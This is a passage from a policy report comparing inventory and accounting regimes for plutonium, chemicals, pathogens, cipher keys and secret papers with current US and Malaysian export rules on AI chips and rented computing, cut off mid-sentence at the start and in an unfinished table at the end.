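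The expected figure was only a projection, because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod and engineers have to calculate it from the fuel's history in the reactor. Some of the plutonium stays behind in the liquid waste. *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (UN News, 2003) reported that the IAEA had acknowledged inadequate measurements of the nuclear material going to waste storage. If the records understate the plutonium in the waste, material that is still on the site appears to be missing. IAEA inspectors had been visiting since 1977, but according to UN News, the agency and Japan did not agree on random sampling of the waste until 1996. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

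In April the science ministry blamed a computational error and revised the shortfall to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The new figure was about 0.9% of the plutonium extracted, within the 1% error the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, but it was enough for seven bombs. Over 26 years, 59 kg averages little more than 2 kg a year, far too small a loss for a yearly balance to detect. The ministry said there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium from the plant. The accounts are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if someone had taken 2 kg a year, so the evidence against theft has to come from guards, seals, cameras and the IAEA's own measurements.

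Similar revisions have occurred outside Japan. In 1977 two US agencies published figures for their unaccounted-for material that differed from those they had formally given Congress. The agencies attributed the differences mainly to their efforts to refine and expand the data, according to GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978).

Another shortage at Tokai-mura had a simpler explanation. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for* (1994), from an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported that about 70 kg of missing plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. That was almost nine significant quantities. A spokesman said that the operator had never expected so much to stick to the production line. Until the operator measured the dust, it could not tell from its books whether the plutonium was stuck in the boxes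 or had been stolen.

### The leak at Sellafield

At THORP, material accounting revealed a loss that the plant's safety instruments had missed. When fuel arrived, staff used reactor records to calculate how much plutonium and uranium each customer had sent. They determined the amounts again after dissolving the fuel, by weighing and sampling the liquid in a tank. The difference between the two figures, called the shipper-receiver difference, normally stayed within 0.45%. In 2004 a pipe feeding that tank began to crack, so the liquid that leaked out was counted in the first figure but not the second.

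Nuclear Engineering International reconstructs the delay from the company's inquiry. In August 2004 a batch of fuel showed a difference of 0.59%, which worried no one. The pipe probably broke open in January 2005. On 17 March the accounts for the next batch showed a difference of 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff attributed it to the complexity of the calculation and kept the plant running. On 13 April the final figure for the first batch was 3.9%. The next day a third batch showed a difference of 9%, twenty times the usual limit. A request went out on 15 April for a camera inspection that weekend, but operations managers did not know the reason for it and postponed it. On 20 April the camera showed a pool of highly radioactive liquid on the floor of a sealed cell.

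Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, put the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities of plutonium. It had begun at least eight months before it was found. The IAEA's timeliness goal for plutonium in spent fuel is three months, so a thief would have had ample time. But all the liquid was still inside the steel-lined cell, and the operator pumped it back into tanks. The plant stayed shut until 2007, and the company paid a £500,000 fine.

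Other warnings had come earlier. A gauge in the drain at the bottom of the cell had signalled a low level 85% of the time since 2000, so staff had learned to ignore it. When the liquid rose, the gauge stuck. In August 2004 a sample from the drain contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. The computer link to the laboratory was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until the leak was discovered. The plant's computers also recorded how much liquid left one tank and how much reached the next. According to Burrows and colleagues, the two figures had begun to diverge, but operators did not routinely look at them.

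The accounts were slow partly because their purpose was to show that nobody had diverted plutonium, and Livens and Bodel note that the figures could take over a month to produce after a batch was finished. The staff's expectations also caused delay. Everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error rather than a leak. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes the same assumption among the safeguards staff, whose job was to investigate such differences. The assumption was reasonable, since most discrepancies in a complicated ledger are errors. People using a chip registry with many late or mistyped entries would learn to assume the same.

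Trying to make the accounts more exact also helped to break the pipe. From 1996, operators stirred the weighing tanks for longer, and at times when the tanks were only partly full, to see whether this would make measurements of the contents more accurate. The tanks hung from the roof so that staff could weigh them. The extra stirring made them swing, and after several years the pipe's metal failed.

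### What Iraq did not declare

NUMEC, Tokai-mura and THORP were all known plants with books that someone could check. Iraq had also accepted IAEA inspection, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The declared fuel was where the records placed it. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those that inspectors had been visiting for years.

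The earlier inspectors had correctly counted what Iraq declared, which was their job, but a material balance cannot reveal undeclared stock. Baker finds that the IAEA's original system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. The weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, although Iraq came close.

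The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that signs it has to declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the uses of every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. To escape detection, a false declaration then has to be consistent with many other records and with these samples.

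Inspectors still have to know where to look, and Baker notes that they depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, as well as on their own more limited information. The protocol made it politically much easier to act on a tip. By Baker's count, the IAEA's system has had no known major failure where the protocol applies. That is encouraging, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations of any nuclear arms treaty under the strongest inspection systems, and the count would not include an undiscovered plant.

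Declarations can also be incomplete without any secret programme. In 2011 the operator of a reactor at Genkai in southern Japan loaded fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium (80 significant quantities), and the reactor then stood idle after the Fukushima disaster. Everyone involved knew where the plutonium was, but according to The Japan Times (2014), officials left it out of their report because they regarded fuel inside a reactor as in use.

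Exports are another gap. Mother Jones (2011) quotes a GAO finding that the responsible US agencies had no comprehensive, current inventory of American nuclear material overseas, including material usable in weapons. Most of the export agreements gave US officials no power to track the material, so they generally took the recipient's word for where it had gone. This is the closest nuclear parallel to exporting AI chips, and the US lost track of the material even though it is far rarer than chips.

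### Declarations of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers goods that mostly have lawful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The convention groups chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that riskier chemicals are subject to stricter verification. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can also be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that plastics manufacturers now use in bulk.

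The schedules also determine which plants a government must declare. It must declare every plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. For Schedule 2, the duty begins at between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. A government must declare a plant making a Schedule 3 chemical only if the plant produces more than 30 tonnes in a year or expects to. These thresholds spare thousands of small firms the paperwork but leave their stocks undeclared.

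Each government also declares its yearly imports and exports of these chemicals, and the OPCW's secretariat compares the declarations. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* describes the basic case, in which one state declares exports to another and the two states' declared quantities do not match. Under OPCW (2022), a difference counts as a discrepancy only if it is larger than the declaration threshold, so a difference of 29 tonnes of phosgene does not count. When there is a discrepancy, the secretariat asks the governments to find the cause.

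Errors in the declarations may be hard to find because the declarations contain annual totals. If an exporter forgets one shipment of 40 tonnes and counts another of the same size twice, its total is still correct. A wrong total does not show which shipment caused the error. The AEC had a better method even in NUMEC's day. The shipper and the receiver both signed a form for each transfer of uranium, and they took any disagreement over the amount to a referee.

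Governments also used to disagree about what counted as an import. A customs office might ignore a drum that spent a week in port on its way to a third country, even though the exporter had already recorded it as delivered. According to the WTO, the convention's members agreed in 2008 to define an import, solely for these declarations, as the physical movement of the chemical into a place under a state's control. A conference of member states still asked for more attention to the mismatches in 2016. OPCW (2017) then reviewed the causes that governments had given for the 2015 discrepancies, and OPCW (2023) was still reporting mismatches. Because two governments can disagree for so many innocent reasons, one mismatch is weak evidence that anybody has diverted a chemical.

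### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. Inspectors could visit the declared sites and check the stock against the list, and by mid-2014 ships had carried the last of it out of the country. The accounting for declared material succeeded despite the civil war.

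It was much harder to establish whether the list was complete. An OPCW team began examining the declaration in 2014 and kept finding gaps. Syria amended its account many times, and some samples contained traces of agents it had never declared. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, almost three years after the declared stock had left the country. The evidence for this sarin came from people and samples at the scene, and checking the declared 1,300 tonnes more carefully would not have exposed it.

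## Inventories of things that can be copied: pathogens, cipher keys and secret papers

Governments have spent decades guarding other things that, like model weights, can be stolen without anything going missing. A microbiologist can grow a new culture from an invisible trace of an old one, and a spy can photograph a page and put it back in the safe.

### Registering pathogens

In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other dangerous organisms and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. The programme had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, about a third of them academic. Its database lists where each organisation is, which agents it may hold and who may handle them. A laboratory needs approval before it sends an agent to another laboratory, and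 the programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

The record-keeping rules for select agents and toxins depend on whether the material can grow. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022), laboratories must keep a written record of organism samples in long-term storage, including the strain, the source, the freezer, and who took the sample out and when. They do not have to keep this inventory for working cultures, which are in use in a current experiment and can multiply overnight. A toxin such as ricin cannot multiply, so the laboratory must record how much is left in each vial after every use. This running record of quantities is the closest of these rules to nuclear accounting, and it applies only to toxins.

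Pathogens can also enter a laboratory's stock without a shipment, because most exist in nature. In 2024 laboratories sent the programme 1,484 reports of agents they had identified, mostly in samples from people and animals. An unregistered laboratory usually has seven days to destroy or transfer such a sample. These receipts are awkward for a material balance because there is no sender's record to compare them with.

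### What a count of vials can show

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) argues against counting vials. A thief needs only a trace from one vial, too little for anyone to notice, and can grow it into a large volume within hours or a day. The theft leaves the number of vials unchanged. The council's committee concluded that such counts give "a false sense of security" and recommended that regulators stop requiring them. It wanted laboratories to record which agents they have, where they keep them, who has access and when, and what the agents are for. It also wanted them to track working cultures and infected animals, as well as freezer contents.

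The committee made an exception for shipments between laboratories. An entire parcel can go missing, and the sender and recipient can compare their records of it.

Reported losses fit the committee's argument. An official report for 2003 to 2006, *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, describes ten cases in which a laboratory could not account for some of its vials, which investigators attributed to poor record-keeping. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses. One laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight cases were also problems with records, such as failing to note that somebody had used up or destroyed a sample. Nobody reported a theft. That is some reassurance about thieves who take whole vials, but a laboratory would not notice or report the kind of theft the committee described.

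Regulators still required laboratories to keep inventories. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2017), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that the agency asked the public how a laboratory could know about a theft without an accurate inventory, and received three replies. One commenter suggested that inspectors accept scientists' word that their records were accurate. Another favoured tamper-evident seals on freezer boxes, and the third wanted two people to authenticate themselves, combined with regular inventory reviews. The CDC promised to keep considering alternatives. Meanwhile, it also required laboratories to record what finally happened to each stored sample, because inspectors could not check holdings at laboratories that left this out.

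A seal protects against copying better than a count does, because a thief has to break it to take even a trace. The Federal Select Agent Program lets a laboratory count the vials in a rarely used box once, tape the box shut and afterwards check only the tape, although inspectors may still open the box and count them. Sealing works only for material that nobody needs to use.

### Vials that nobody had recorded

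Counting is more useful for finding unrecorded stock. In January 2009, staff at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, checked a box that was supposed to hold 16 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus and found 20. The laboratory suspended research while staff spent almost four months searching all 335 of its freezers and refrigerators. CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* reported that they found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, equal to 13% of the roughly 70,000 items in the catalogue. Some contained the agents of Ebola, plague and anthrax.

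Most of the vials had belonged to scientists who had since retired or left, and some dated from the Korean War. In a memo quoted in Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*, the commander also blamed accounting and transcription errors.

Officials said that nothing was missing from the 70,000 catalogued items. Three vials had seemed to be missing the year before, but Army investigators concluded that staff had probably used them up without updating the database. These findings are little evidence about the other 9,200 vials, because before the search a thief could have taken an entire vial without the records showing a loss.

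In 2014, a scientist clearing a cold room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had laboratories, found 12 cardboard boxes on a back shelf. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, keep the virus. Some of the forgotten samples were live, according to ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?*.

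The FDA (2016) concluded from the labels that the vials dated from about 1946 to 1964, before the building existed. It could not determine who made them or how they got there. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no single person was responsible for everything in it. The agency did not make a complete inventory in 1980, when the world's smallpox stocks were supposed to go to the two official stores, or in 2003, when the select agent programme began.

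The FDA then searched all its storage areas, including those where it did not expect to find anything dangerous. It made one named person responsible for each storage unit. Scientists who leave must now transfer their samples to a new owner or destroy them.

### Vetting people and logging access

Access controls have supplemented the count of vials. Anyone who wants to handle a listed agent must first pass an FBI records check and repeat it every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme barred 18 people that year, most of them because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. The agents must stay in registered rooms. The National Research Council recommended that laboratories control entry to these rooms with electronic identity cards and log everyone who enters or leaves.

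The committee was less keen on requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handles a dangerous agent. The directors of the major US maximum-containment laboratories argued that this could make the work less safe, for example by bringing people into the laboratory just to satisfy the rule. They preferred video monitoring. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found neither method effective as laboratories then used them. Biological work involves small movements that are hard to interpret, and National Research Council members noted that even a careful observer might miss the theft of a tiny amount.

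Vetting is also a weak defence against someone the laboratory already trusts. In 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, had acted alone in sending the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had killed himself after learning that prosecutors would charge him, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from someone authorised to work with it. Investigators had used mutations in the spores to link the letters to a flask in his charge, and had then investigated the other people with access to it. A later review by the National Academies found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Access records helped investigators draw up a list of suspects only after the letters had arrived.

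### Accounting for cipher keys

Armed forces have a similar problem with cipher keys, which can be copied exactly, like a weights file. A key is a string of random digits that sets up a cipher machine, and the sender and recipient of a message need the same one. An enemy who captures the machine still needs the key to read the messages.

In the US military, each unit that holds cipher keys has a custodian, who signs for them when they arrive, issues them to users against a signature and reports to a central office. Each item has a code for its class of accountability. In the strictest class, the central office tracks every item by serial number until it is destroyed. In other classes, the office tracks only the quantity, or leaves the tracking to the unit once it has confirmed receipt. Custodians check their keys against the list twice a year, and again whenever a new custodian or commander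 takes over.

Many printed keys come in segments, one for each day. When a segment expires, the user destroys it in front of a witness, and both sign a form with a line for every day of the month. An auditor can then account for every segment, including those already destroyed.

The Navy also keeps accounts of keys that exist only as electronic files. Its manual *EKMS-1E* (2017) describes a computer system that generates, distributes, accounts for and destroys them automatically. Some accountability classes apply only to electronic keys, so even a file can have a custodian and a destruction record. But a record that somebody deleted a file is evidence only about that copy. The system also lets machines pass keys to each other in encrypted form, so fewer people ever have a readable copy. This prevents some thefts that the accounts could never detect.

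### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. According to USNI News (2014), the papers he first brought to the Soviets included a key list with the following month's settings for the KL-47, an American cipher machine. The Soviets already had similar papers from another spy, so they could tell that Walker's list was genuine by comparing the markings and format.

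The Soviets later gave Walker a miniature camera for photographing documents and keys, according to Crypto Museum's *John Walker*. He recruited his brother, his son and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who was also a Navy communications specialist. Crypto Museum estimates that the ring allowed the Soviets to decrypt at least a million confidential documents.

In January 1968, the same month that Walker began supplying key lists, North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board, the cipher machine that US forces used most. The Navy therefore knew that its machines were no longer secret. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed services were not overly worried, because they assumed that nobody could read their messages without the key lists.

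A key list that has been photographed is still in the safe at the next inventory. Its user can destroy it on schedule, and a witness can honestly sign the form. The Navy's key records could therefore have been accurate throughout the 17 years, and accounts of the case do not credit an inventory with exposing Walker. His former wife exposed him by going to the FBI in 1984, according to *Walker Family Spy Ring*. The FBI arrested the four men in May 1985, according to CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*.

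Afterwards the Navy tightened its control over access. In a comment on Schneier's security blog (2005), a reader who had dealt with the aftermath recalled that cryptographic material came to require two-person control, which he called "a scheduling nightmare". The rule would not have stopped two spies who worked together, but it makes more sense for key lists than for pathogens, since a colleague is much more likely to notice a camera than a trace of bacteria.

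### Replacing a compromised key

Keys have another protection, which does not depend on the accounts. Each key is valid for a fixed period, such as a day or a month, and then a new one replaces it. If the Navy learns that somebody has stolen a key, it can switch to a new one early, and the stolen key will not decrypt any message sent after the switch.

Replacing keys routinely limits the damage even when nobody has noticed a theft. If Walker had copied one month's key list and stopped, the Soviets could have read one month of traffic on the systems it covered. To keep reading, they needed a new list every month, so Walker had to keep stealing and risking discovery. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he had to rely on Whitworth, who still had access.

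Supersession does not protect old messages, because an enemy who has recorded them can read them after obtaining the right key, even if it expired long ago. It also offers little protection against a thief with a steady supply of new keys, which the Soviets had for most of two decades. An emergency change of keys might have cut them off for a while, but someone would first have had to suspect a theft.

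### Numbered copies of secret papers

Governments number the copies of some of their most sensitive papers. Suppose a ministry prints 12 copies of a report, marks each with its own number and makes every reader sign for the copy they borrow. An official can check at any time that all 12 are in their safes or with the people who signed for them. As with a key list, this check does not reveal whether a reader photographed a copy.

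Copy numbers become more useful after a leak. If a newspaper prints a page with a handwritten note that appears only on copy 7, investigators can start with the people who signed for that copy. Some organisations make this easier by giving each copy slightly different wording. A careful leaker will retype or paraphrase the text to remove such clues, so investigators must then consider the readers of all 12 copies. The log still helps if there were 20 readers, but much less if there were 2,000. Even a short list shows only who had the opportunity to leak the report, and it omits anyone who read it over a colleague's shoulder.

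The Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, had about 15 official copies. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation with authorised access, began taking volumes from a RAND safe, photocopying them at night and returning them. *The New York Times* started publishing extracts in June 1971. Ellsberg soon came under suspicion because so few people had been able to read the whole study, but a count of the official copies would not have shown that he had made another.

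### Making a stolen copy useless

Much of this practice could carry over to model weights. A developer can put a named person in charge of each place where it stores them, vet the people with access, log what they do and require a second person to approve a transfer. It can compare records when a file moves between sites, as laboratories do with pathogens. It can also have departing staff hand over the copies they were responsible for, so that none are forgotten on an old server as the vials were in the cold room. Seals are less promising, because a company that serves customers has to keep its weights in constant use. Weights can also be stolen over a network, without a thief having to carry anything out of the building as with a vial or a roll of film.

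Responses to a theft are harder to apply to model weights. The National Research Council noted that an effective vaccine or treatment makes a pathogen less valuable as a weapon. A navy can issue new keys, and a general whose plans have leaked can change them. Each response leaves the stolen copy intact but changes something the thief needs to make use of it, such as a population without immunity or a cipher machine that still accepts the old key.

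Someone who steals a weights file needs only enough chips to run it, and those chips may be in a country where the developer has no influence. The developer can train a better model, but the stolen one will still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. Fixing the software flaws that the stolen model could exploit would work a little like a vaccine, but it would protect only against that use. It is not obvious what the developer could change to protect against most other uses.

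## What export rules now record about chips and rented computing

US export controls are the main source of official records about AI chips. BIS wrote these rules to keep advanced chips from certain buyers, not to count them, so most of the records exist because an exporter had to ask for permission or show that it did not need any. Their usefulness for material accounting depends on who must record what, at which point in a chip's life, and whether anyone checks the records against the actual chips.

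### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them in October 2022, according to its 2023 rule. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes further limits on supplying Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. At first the rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections to China. BIS dropped the connection speed test a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new rule covered any chip that exceeded a limit on either total processing performance or performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the silicon. Without the density limit, a buyer could match the performance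 of one controlled chip by combining several small uncontrolled ones.

The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to about 45 countries and introduced a headquarters test. If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, the exporter needs a licence wherever the chips are going. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore need a licence, and an exporter has to find out who owns the buyer as well as where it is.

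A licence application names the buyer, the goods and their intended use. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants in August 2026 also had to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips in each item. BIS accepted a lighter procedure for some less powerful chips. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that an exporter selling these chips to China had to notify BIS, wait 25 days and hold a written purchase order. For sales to many other countries, the exporter needed only the purchase order. BIS would therefore be told about the sales to China but not about those other sales, although exporters have to keep their own documents for five years.

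Much of what exporters record about the final user comes from the buyer. BIS's customer guidance lets exporters rely on a customer's statements unless a red flag obliges them to verify. It forbids them to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real destination. If a buyer lies plausibly, an exporter who asks honest questions can still produce complete paperwork for a smuggled server.

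### Duties on chip makers and packagers

A foundry that makes wafers from a customer's design may not know what the finished chip is for or who is behind the customer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show that it is not.

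A follow-up notice, BIS (2026), summarises the ways to overcome this presumption. They depend on whether BIS has approved the designer, whether it meets published criteria that make it "authorized", or whether an approved packaging firm is involved. A packager can attest, for example, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well below the H100's 80 billion. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers from certain countries. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without approval face immediate disruption.

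Few plants make the chips, so the start of the supply chain is a good place to keep records. But BIS designed this rule to catch front companies, and it requires foundries to report their dealings with newer designers, which are the most likely to be fronts. Nvidia is an approved designer, so these reports contain little about the chips that make up most of the world's stock. The natural first entry in a ledger would be the number of good dies a foundry made for Nvidia last year. A foundry could give BIS that number, but the rule wasn't designed to collect it.

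### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much more ambitious scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Three of its limits could have worked only if someone kept a running total.

The limit on small orders applied to each customer, so a company could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes certificates from buyers, and notices to BIS when a buyer reached its yearly limit or before a large shipment.

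Most countries would also have had a national allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) over three years. According to the instructions on CustomsMobile, applicants should file separately for each such country and calculate its TPP.

The limit on large companies went further. A company with the rule's "universal" status would have had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries. If it came from the United States or a close ally, it could have put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside an approved group of countries, according to the text on CustomsMobile. To calculate that percentage, a company would have had to know its worldwide stock and update the figure whenever it bought, moved or retired chips, which is closer to keeping an inventory than anything in the rules now in force.

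No one ever had to do these calculations for BIS. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters then had to work out which older duties still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance that the headquarters test did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). BIS formally removed the rule, including its control on model weights, in November 2026.

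### Chips sold to China

BIS had normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The limit includes the H200 (15,832) but excludes the B200 (about 36,000).

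The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on quantity. An exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s for American use, it could send China at most 300,000. The exporter therefore has to keep two running totals for each product. The cap protects American supply and doesn't show where any chip is, but it does give BIS a figure for how many chips China has received.

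The buyer in China must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips have the capabilities stated in the licence application. This test is the only routine examination of the goods themselves in the current rules. It guards well against exporters passing off a stronger chip as a weaker one, but it gives BIS no information about what happens to the chips after they arrive.

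### Five countries and their exemptions

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS collects comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the four Asian countries rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, well above their usual economic rank, as controls on China tightened. In deciding on a licence, BIS weighs how well the country's export controls work and how much its government cooperates on enforcement.

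There is an exemption for recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States. It covers the large American cloud companies, and it comes with the most regular reporting duty in the whole body of rules. The exporter must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists its contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
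- the final destination and any additional end-users
- the control list number, product name and stock-keeping code
- the TPP, the quantity and the date

In accounting terms, the report is a record of receipts. It leaves out serial numbers, although the manufacturer has them. Suppose an American cloud company in Malaysia receives 10,000 chips of one model in March, and in June a customs officer in Hong Kong finds a chip of the same model in a suitcase. The report cannot show whether that chip was one of the 10,000.

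The reports also don't track a chip after delivery. US law defines a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or the end-user, so a company that moves its own chips to another of its buildings in the same city has not made a transfer. It also doesn't have to file anything if it scraps them.

In July 2026 BIS published a rule with separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, giving it "enhanced favorable treatment". A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes it will approve exports there that still need a licence. According to Holland & Knight, transactions that involve only companies BIS has approved in advance need no licence. BIS does its main check on those companies once, rather than at each sale.

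Most of the richest countries are in neither group. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a data centre in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers. These sales need no licence and produce no monthly report. A sale inside the United States is not an export. BIS therefore collects the most detail about places where it expects smuggling, which makes sense for enforcement but leaves most of the world's AI chips out of these records.

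### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosures

MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), an announcement by Malaysia's trade ministry, made all such movements subject to a permit with immediate effect. The legal power behind it is narrower, a catch-all clause that obliges people to notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody will misuse the goods. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* and Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* both describe the duty to notify as depending on that knowledge or suspicion. An exporter who suspects nothing, or claims to suspect nothing, may therefore never appear in the ministry's records.

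The permit does not apply to imports. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, chips like the H100) they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating.

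If the ministry recorded every import and re-export, it could calculate how many chips should be in the country. No other government has announced anything so close to a national material balance for AI chips. But The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the disclosures would cover only GPUs under US control, and that the government expects to table the bill in 2027. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

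Electricity records would be a weak substitute for inspection. The technology site Tom's Hardware argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many chips a building holds from its power use alone. A chip draws much less power when idle, so a building with 5,000 busy chips can use about as much electricity as one with many more that are partly idle. Inspectors would still have reason to visit a building that reportedly holds 10,000 chips but uses almost no power.

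### Computing for users who never touch a chip

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. Their Chinese employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model to take back to China. If each server held eight H100s, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, or 38 million TPP. An inspector who counted the chips before and after the visit would have found them all still in the data centre and still held by their rightful owner.

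There are no good official figures on how common this is. Much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity is in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and Chinese companies are important tenants there. The Straits Times reported that when The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, asked the Malaysian trade ministry in November 2026, the ministry did not have details of operators' customers in China, so it could not calculate what share of Johor's capacity they lease. Operators had never had to disclose those details, and confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Some operators may not know themselves, because a colocation operator, which provides the building and power for other companies' machines, often cannot see who is using the computing.

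WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that computing capacity supplied as a service was outside the export rules, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. In November 2026 BIS stated that its 2023 rule requires, and had always required, a licence when a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing. It encouraged companies that had broken the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business.

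### The 12 million TPP threshold

The new control applies worldwide, whether or not most of the customers are Chinese. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a foreign data centre where companies from the listed countries have, or will have, access to more than 12 million TPP. The listed countries are Macau and about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The headquarters test again determines which companies count as being from these countries.

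BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, the conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

Access to 757 H100s is therefore just within the limit, and the 758th exceeds it. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
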